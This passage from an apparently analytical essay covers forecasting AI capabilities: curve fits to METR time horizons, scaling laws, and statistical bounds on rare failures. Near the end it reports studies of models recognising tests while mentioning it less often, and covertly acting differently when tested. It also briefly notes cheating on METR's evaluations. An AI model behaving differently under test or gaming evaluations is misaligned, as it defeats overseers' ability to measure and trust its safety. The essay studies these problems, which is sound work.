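| Two technologies, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 | Probability of the task results |

The single S-curve scores best by a wide margin, but it is the only curve whose fitting procedure minimised the quantity in the table. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that every curve was scored on the data used to fit it. The two-technology models are easier to compare with each other, and among them the S-curves do far better than the exponentials, though this result still depends on measuring errors in minutes.

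Fitting a curve to horizons in minutes makes it depend almost entirely on the last few systems, while fitting it to their logarithms gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. For example, GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes, so a curve that is 10% too high for it misses by 13.7 minutes and adds 188 to the total squared error. A curve that doubles the horizon of an early system from 4 minutes to 8 adds only 16. In logarithms, the 10% miss adds 0.009 and the twofold miss adds 0.48.

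Logarithms suit these data better than raw minutes do. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 3 hours below the estimate to more than 15 hours above it, a range that is very lopsided in minutes but much less so in ratios. Measurement error also grows with the horizon, so an analyst who squares errors in minutes gives the most weight to the least certain results.

The same choice decided a dispute in 2025 over whether the horizon was on course to become infinite. One analyst fitted a hyperbola, in which the horizon is proportional to $1/(t_1-t)^q$ and becomes infinite at the date $t_1$. With $q = 2$, its total squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for an exponential. A critic found that the code had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the horizons. When the critic fitted both to the horizons, the exponential's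 error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted better when both were fitted in logarithms, and the first analyst accepted the correction. But the critic also tried a curve with much faster future growth and an S-curve with much slower growth, and both fitted about as well as the exponential.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a harder problem that underlies the choice of error measure, arguing that AI capability has no natural scale. METR estimates a horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, AI would have progressed more between these two versions than in its entire history up to Opus 4.5, which few people believe. Lewis points out that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the raw share of METR's tasks that a system completes, with each doubling of the horizon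 corresponding to about 6 more percentage points. He suspects that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty for them, in which case steady progress in ability would appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

Other benchmarks share the problem. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, as its example. A system that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but we can't tell from the scores how much better.

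An exponential in minutes is a straight line in doublings, and both reach one month on the same day, so changing the scale doesn't by itself change a forecast. But the scale affects which curves look simple enough to try and which errors count as large, so it works like an unstated prior. Analysts should at least report whether their preferred curve still fits best on the other scale.

Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure, since people already know what a dollar is worth. But measuring in dollars still leaves open the shape of the curve. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would pass $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group found this extrapolation somewhat silly, because every earlier technology sector that grew so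 fast eventually levelled off.

### Scoring the curves on later data

The second position would choose models by how well they forecast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closest to this. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of capability: the logarithm of METR's horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. They fitted each curve to the early systems, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more system and repeated the process. They had chosen the six-month forecast as the main test in advance.

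On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. Across those three, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

The two-line model outperformed one in which an algorithm searched the data for a single bend. People who knew how developers had changed their training in 2024 chose how to split the data between the two lines. As in Dawes's studies, experts contributed most by identifying the right variable.

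However, the test makes the split look more useful for forecasting than it was, because Epoch AI drew up its list of curves in 2026. Its tests on METR's data begin in January 2024, eight months before o1-preview, when no forecaster could have drawn a line for reasoning models. Adding a split after a break has happened also doesn't help predict the next one.

The ranking of the curves is also uncertain. Epoch AI dropped observations one at a time, or in blocks, to see whether another curve would rank first. Several accelerating curves stayed close to the best on each measure, so the analysts declined to name a precise growth rate. In their longest test, they forecast 12 months ahead. Moss's dates for a 125-year horizon are three to seven years away, and nobody has a record of using these curves to forecast AI capabilities that far ahead.

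Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both attribute the 2024 speed-up in AI capabilities to reasoning models, but they make opposite forecasts because identifying the cause did not establish which curve to fit. Epoch AI fits those models with a straight line that keeps rising, while Ge and colleagues fit them with an S-curve that was due to start slowing in June 2026.

The acceleration may be partly an artefact of the tests. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and Lewis finds that progress speeds up at about the point where systems have mastered the short set. If the longer tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply, a steady improvement in ability will raise the measured horizon faster once systems reach those tasks. Something similar could have happened to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly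 in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separate systems about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. WeirdML, which is a single benchmark rather than a combination, showed no acceleration.

Epoch AI explains the WeirdML result differently. It points out that systems get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained them for, and that there was only about a year of earlier results to compare with. Both explanations fit the result, and Lewis calls his own far from conclusive. An evaluator could test his by running old and new systems on one fixed set of tasks that all separate systems equally sharply and checking whether the kink disappears, which would mean the tests had caused it.

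### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) relies most heavily on theory. It forecasts the arrival of an *automated coder*, a system that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The model starts from METR's trend and adjusts it for three reasons. Growth in computing power and staff will probably slow, which bends the trend down. AI systems will speed up AI research, which bends it up. The group also expects each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, even without help from automated research.

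The argument for that last bend is that if AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite. An exponential never becomes infinite, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. At a constant 4.3 months per doubling, the horizon takes 45 months to grow from one month to 125 years. Suppose instead that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the figure the group used in its first model in April 2025. The same growth then takes 29 months. After 43 months the horizon is infinite, because the doubling times add up to

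$$4.3\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.3}{1-0.9} = 43$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, reported that removing the assumption while keeping his other settings delayed his date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, even a pure exponential reached it in 2030. Whether to fit the whole record or only the recent part therefore matters almost as much as whether to assume faster-than-exponential growth.

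The group's rule of thumb for how far to trust a trend has the same weakness. Under this rule, a trend should continue for about as long as it has already lasted. At the end of 2025, a trend starting with GPT-2 would therefore have been expected to continue until late 2032, but one starting with o1-preview only until spring 2027.

In the discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, a physicist objected that no finite system can have an infinite horizon. Chess programs play far better than any person, yet they can't solve infinitely long puzzles. A system also doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. A programmer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software spends about ten years on it, so a reliable ten-year horizon would already be beyond any individual. An ordinary exponential could reach that point and continue past it.

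The authors replied with a toy model. An AI system is ahead of a person at first but gains less from extra time. Suppose the system starts 10 points ahead, the person gains 1 point an hour, and the system gains $a$ points an hour. The person catches up after

$$t = \frac{10}{1-a}\ \text{hours}$$

The horizon is 20 hours if $a$ is 0.5, 100 hours if $a$ is 0.9 and 1,000 hours if $a$ is 0.99. When $a$ reaches 1, the person never catches up. If $a$ rises by the same amount each year, the horizon follows a hyperbola.

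The physicist answered that extra time brings diminishing returns, and that any finite mind eventually stops improving. This doesn't refute the toy model, because a person who stops improving below the system's level never catches up. The two sides disagree partly because they define the horizon differently. In the toy model, the horizon is the point at which a person overtakes the system, which can be infinite. METR's horizon depends on the system's own success rate, and any finite system will fail on some sufficiently long task. The objection is right about METR's horizon, which is the quantity the forecast extends.

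Even on the toy model's definition, the argument shows only where the curve ends, not when it starts to bend. A forecaster could accept the argument and still expect an ordinary exponential well past 125 years. The premise that AI will surpass people at every length also assumes that the curve won't level off.

The AI Futures Project takes the third position, stating its assumptions as probabilities and running many simulations. In principle, data can revise any of these assumptions. But data can barely revise the assumption of a faster-than-exponential bend, as Moss found when his singularity date stayed at its prior. For the bend, the model therefore works as if theory had fixed the curve's form.

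The group says it chose many of the parameter values by intuition. The model's median is late 2030, but Lifland's own is mid-2032, mainly because he allows for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. His 80% range runs from 2027 to 2085. Changes to the theory have moved the forecasts more than new data have. The date for a closely related milestone went from January 2027 in the first model to December 2031 in this one. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimated effect of early automation, partly because the first model contained a bug and neglected diminishing returns. New parameter values, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power needed for experiments each added about another year.

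Kokotajlo doesn't treat the 2024 speed-up as confirmation of the theory, because other benchmarks sped up too and the theory doesn't explain why they would. He thought it more likely that companies had rapidly expanded one kind of training, reinforcement learning, and would soon be unable to keep up that pace.

### How the forecasts have done

The single S-curve is the easiest to check. An S-curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's estimates for the systems on either side of 6 June 2025, which are 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. The ceiling is therefore between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

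Ge and colleagues published in February 2026, using systems released up to November 2025. METR had already put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, although the margin of error for that estimate extended below the curve's ceiling. Opus 4.6 came out the same month as the paper, with an estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes, more than three times the ceiling. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Even METR's lowest corrected estimate, 5 hours 20 minutes, is too high for the curve, which was the first to fail despite having the smallest error in the table.

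The two-technology model is harder to judge. Its forecasts matched those of METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattened only after that. Both sets of forecasts were probably too low well before then. METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, would have taken it from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to about 7 hours by July, but Opus 4.6 had already passed that in February. A defender could refit the model with a higher ceiling after every failure, so the claim that a plateau is near is testable only if she states the ceiling in advance.

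METR's measurements also became unreliable at about the time the two forecasts diverged. METR doesn't trust values above 16 hours on the suite it used then, and in late June METR (2026) got no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating. Newsroom America says METR's November update found some capabilities still on an exponential path, which is evidence against a plateau so far, at least on tasks that a program can score. The longer tasks in that update may create a new join in the suite, so evaluators should be cautious about interpreting a change of slope there as a change in AI progress.

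Forecasts of fast progress have had mixed results. A reader replying to tdo noted that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of that year. GPT-5 was at 25 minutes in August, and METR's figure for what was probably Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, about a sixth of the forecast. But Naam reports that METR's chart shows Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026. The forecast may have been only a few months early, although one system near the top of the suite is weak evidence.

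METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the clearest claim of recent acceleration. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi adds that the released systems alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but that unreleased systems make the acceleration clear. The estimated trend can therefore depend as much on which systems are included as on which curve is fitted.

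METR judged that AI-assisted research probably caused most of the speed-up. If so, the AI Futures Project was right that automation would bend the trend upwards, but the speed-up isn't evidence that doublings get easier by themselves. Outsiders can't check METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

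All these forecasts concern benchmarks. By Naam's figures, AI systems are 80% reliable on real research tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so if performance on real work improved at the benchmark's pace, it would stay only about 22 months behind. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Unless people gave the newer systems harder work, the lag will keep getting longer, and even the correct curve for METR's tasks would give dates that are too early for real work.

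## Scaling laws, and failures too rare to observe

The amount of data available in AI evaluation depends on the question. Anyone forecasting the capability trend has only a couple of dozen frontier AI systems to study, and cannot add more from past years. A developer planning its next system has far more data, because it can train hundreds of small models and measure each one. But it has no data on failures of that system that no tester has ever seen.

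### Fitting a law to training loss

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, meaning a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its *loss* is its average log score per token with the sign reversed, so lower is better. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or computing power. The most widely used one for loss comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022:

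$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in the model, $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became. The developer trains small models of various sizes on different amounts of text, fits the formula's five constants to the measured losses, and then puts in a larger $N$ and $D$.

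The formula also helps the developer divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training text. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so increasing one means reducing the other. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, using a different formula with no floor, concluded that most extra computing power should go into bigger models. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter.

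Hoffmann's team had estimated the best balance in three ways, including by fitting the formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the same formula. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods and Chinchilla itself, while the new constants implied about 20. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up, so the program searching for the best constants stopped too early.

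At 70 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla's computing budget would train a 37-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, instead of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion. By the refitted formula, a developer who followed that advice would need about 17% more computing power to match Chinchilla's loss, which is expensive when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The same bug made the original result look very precise. Hoffmann's team gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how fast a model should grow with the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Their estimate was 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02.

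### How far the law can be extended

Developers can test a scaling law by training a larger model and comparing its loss with the forecast. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that a law fitted to small language models correctly predicted the loss of a run with eight times the largest computing budget in the fit. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that a law for models trained on particle-physics data predicted the losses of five new models to within 0.7%. Those models were trained with up to 113 times the largest budget in the fit.

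These are much better forecasts than anyone has made of time horizons, but a small error in the loss can correspond to a large error in computing power. At Chinchilla's scale, the refitted formula predicts a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor and only the remaining 0.16 can be reduced with more computing power. A loss 1% higher than forecast is therefore about what the developer would have got with half the computing power.

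*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's errors also grew as the gap in computing power between the fitted models and the new ones widened. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with one that combines its features with those of Kaplan's. On one large set of training runs, both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation in loss, but the combined formula's error for larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's.

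Even when the developer is sure of the formula, many sets of constants may fit the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. They compared the forecasts at 300 times the largest training budget. Depending on the data set, the most pessimistic fit required 14 to 146 times as much computing power as the most optimistic to reach a given loss. Some of this range arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit by 2% to 180%. But a better search would not always help. In an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold. Breiman had found the same ambiguity among regressions that fit about equally well.

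Hundreds of training runs therefore justify a forecast one or two orders of magnitude ahead, provided the developer holds out her largest runs as a test and doesn't change how she trains the models. The law is still an empirical pattern, not a theory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the pattern has held over six orders of magnitude of model size but describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees".

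### From loss to performance

Users care about what a model can do, which loss measures only indirectly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported *emergent* abilities, which small models appear to lack completely and larger ones suddenly show. If abilities do appear this way, nobody can forecast them by extrapolating from small models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump can come from how evaluators score the task. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. As its chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of solving the whole problem goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. An evaluator who scores only whole problems would see a sudden ability, even though the model improved steadily at the individual steps.

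This explains many jumps well, and it gives evaluators something useful to measure before a jump occurs. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from later studies that a better choice of measure reduces the irregular behaviour without eliminating it. Evaluators also have to convert the finer measure back into success on the whole task, because a ten-step plan with one wrong step may be worthless to the person who asked for it.

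Sudden jumps are only one way performance can depart from a smooth curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, was very noisy or showed no trend.

The results also depended on details of the setup. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one laboratory's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, partly because the two laboratories offered different numbers of answer choices. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on a different body of text, the ranking of two training data sets reversed. One of the failures, on a reading test, was simple to fix, because a trend appeared once the models covered a wider range of losses.

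Later tests are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times the fitted training budget, with an average error below 3 percentage points. But the fit left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, where a sudden ability would not yet be visible, so the method works for abilities that have already begun to appear.

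*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced fixed curves with a neural network that predicts each model's later accuracy from its accuracy earlier in training. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The second position would favour the network here, because public training records provide plenty of outcomes to learn from.

Knowing what must stay fixed for a relation to hold also helps. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, one study found that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training text is fixed, even if the developer changes the model's size or design. This correspondence concerns *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this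 can greatly change its performance even when pretraining computing power stays the same. In Haavelmo's terms, the relation between loss and performance is less autonomous than the relation between size and loss, because performance also depends on everything the developer does after pretraining.

### Backtests of agent forecasts

People outside the AI companies usually know a frontier model's release date, but not its loss or even how much computing power went into it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of forecasting benchmark scores from information such as release dates.

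Two of the methods used an S-curve to predict the score directly from computing power or release date. The other four used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to predict the score from that measure. The measure was either the Elo rating, which comes from users choosing between two models' answers, or the single factor that best summarises a model's scores on several benchmarks. The forecasters fitted each method to earlier models and predicted later ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for the best models of their time, in percentage points.

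| Intermediate measure | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The common factor improved forecasts from both release dates and computing power. The Elo rating improved forecasts from release dates but made those from computing power much worse. This may be noise, since few of the 38 models were ever the best of their time. The ranking of the six methods is therefore weak evidence, but such forecasts are probably off by roughly 10 points.

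Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast how well *agents*, systems that use tools and take many steps, would do by January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, they forecast 54% for models with simple software around them and 87% for models with the best available software. The 33-point gap is more than three times the method's typical error. In their data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with simple software and 62% with the best public software. The effort people put into getting good results from a model can therefore matter more than the forecaster's choice of curve. The backtests don't cover this problem, because none of the six benchmarks involved agents.

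### What a clean record proves

Forecasters of benchmark scores can at least find out how wrong they were. With the most serious failures, such as a system helping someone make a weapon that causes mass deaths, the aim is never to see an outcome at all. Suppose a system has passed every test so far. If its true chance of failure is $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a record this good would have only a 5% chance:

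$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand trials without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If people then use the system 10 million times, that record is compatible with as many as 30,000 failures. To show that fewer than one failure should be expected in 10 million uses, the evaluator would need 30 million trials without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934. Nobody has found a way to get a tighter bound from the same trials without adding assumptions.

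In practice the bound is usually worse, because tests resemble each other. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 7,725 test queries, which were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. If results for paraphrases of the same query had a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for correlated results, the full set would provide only as much information as about 594 independent queries. Observing no failures would then give an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate, instead of 0.04%.

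Evaluators can also estimate how likely a *new kind* of failure is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The method uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once to estimate the chance that the next case will be of an unseen type. If testers ran 1,000 sessions and saw four kinds of failure only once each, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session would be 0.4%.

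A developer who checks the result every day and stops as soon as it looks good will stop too early more often than a 95% bound allows. Li and colleagues derive a bound that stays valid however often she checks. The basic form of their method assumes that test inputs come from the same source as inputs in real use.

### Forecasting from near misses

A clean record also discards information, because some of the passes were closer to failure than others. The same prompt can produce different responses, so a query that gets a safe answer today may have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that never occurred in testing:

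1. For each of $m$ test queries, estimate the probability $p$ that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. This can come from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words, or from sampling many responses.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. With 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score.
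4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, where $S$ is the share of queries with scores above $\psi$.
5. Extend the line to find the score that one query in $n$ would reach, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in real use, and convert it back into a probability.

A straight line in these units means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the worst query's failure rate by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 produces the behaviour at a rate of at least one in $10^6$ tries, and one in 1,000 at a rate of at least one in $10^4$. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so the method multiplies it by two thirds for each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 queries should then produce the behaviour about 0.2% of the time, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%.

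The forecast depends heavily on that line staying straight. If the exponent instead kept falling by two, which fits the same two points, the worst of 10,000 queries would produce the behaviour 1% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 would produce it every time.

*Extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives the line some support. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest of many independent values tends towards one of three shapes. The line is right for one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues defend that choice partly by analogy with scaling laws for loss. The analogy is suggestive, but it is not a derivation, and they have no theory of why a language model gives dangerous answers.

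They tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. In forecasts of how often very risky queries would occur, their method's typical error was roughly sixfold with 1,000 test queries, while the bell curve was wrong by a factor of thousands.

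These results are impressive because the test set didn't contain the failures being forecast. But the forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, and popular systems receive billions. All the queries for a given substance also came from one source, so the test set was a fair sample of the later queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that such errors can arise when a small share of prompts is especially dangerous. If the share is one in 300, a test set of 44 prompts will contain none of them 86% of the time, while 900 prompts in real use will almost certainly include some. When the test set contains none, the fitted line describes only the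 ordinary prompts, much as a weather model trained without strong cyclones described only weak ones.

Their remedy was to train the AI models so that the line fitted better, instead of changing the forecast. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in an artificial password game and about threefold on the toxic prompts. But a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. In the password game, for example, a model could have learned to reveal the password later in its answer, past the part that the score measured. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in thousands of longer responses and found no leaks.

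### When a system can recognise a test

The clean-trial bound and the extreme-value forecast both depend on a system behaving the same way in testing as in use. Engineers can assume this of brakes or turbine blades, but some AI systems can tell when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify tests of its values from transcripts, and often their exact purpose.

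AI systems seem to be getting better at recognizing tests while mentioning them less often. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute asked two of Anthropic's systems after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the system mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only those remarks would have concluded that the newer system recognized fewer tests.

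*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. In every one, a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.7. This shows that the information is present, but not that the models act on it. Better evidence that they do comes from experiments in which researchers added or removed a model's reasoning about being tested, which changed how often it took covert actions.

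Suppose a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Only the tests it mistakes for real use then count towards the bound on its failure rate. If it recognises 45.5% of 1,000 tests, the other 545 give a bound of 0.55% instead of 0.3%. If it recognises 99%, the remaining ten give a bound of 26%. Making the tests harder to recognise, for example by using real past requests from users, would then improve the estimate much more than running more tests of the same kind.

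### What theory would have to supply

A theory that explained how failures arise could greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that a harmful response gets through only if two safeguards both fail, and that each has passed 3,000 trials of its own. If nothing is known about how their failures are related, the method in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives an upper bound of $3/6{,}000$, or one in 2,000, on the probability that a harmful response gets through. Testing the whole system 6,000 times without a failure would give the same bound. If the safeguards fail independently, the bound falls to one in 4 million.

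Assuming independence therefore makes a factor-of-2,000 difference here, but the trials can't establish independence because neither safeguard ever failed. Someone has to show from how the safeguards work that whatever defeats one won't defeat the other. This would be hard for two safeguards built from similar language models, since the same trick might defeat both.

The extreme-value forecast needs a different kind of theory, one that identifies which kinds of input are dangerous so that evaluators can include them in the test set. For test recognition, the theory would have to identify what inside a system causes the bad behaviour and show that the same cause operates in both testing and use. Existing theory does neither reliably.

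Developers' safety reports rest on more modest evidence. Citing reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, Jones and colleagues write that developers usually run a set of test queries and flag a risk if any response shows the behaviour they are testing for. Developers also test for dangerous capabilities, and some combine the results in a *safety case*, which Schwarzer and Niekum define as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

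The capability tests avoid the problem of rare failures. If a system can't do something even when skilled people try hard to make it, nobody needs to know how often it would. This argument is sound, but it depends on how hard the testers try. A tester who gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet only simple software would have measured about half the programming ability that others did. Once a system has a dangerous capability, the argument no longer works, and the developer has to argue instead that the system's safeguards will hold. When the estimated risk is very small, the chance that this second argument is flawed may be larger than the estimate.
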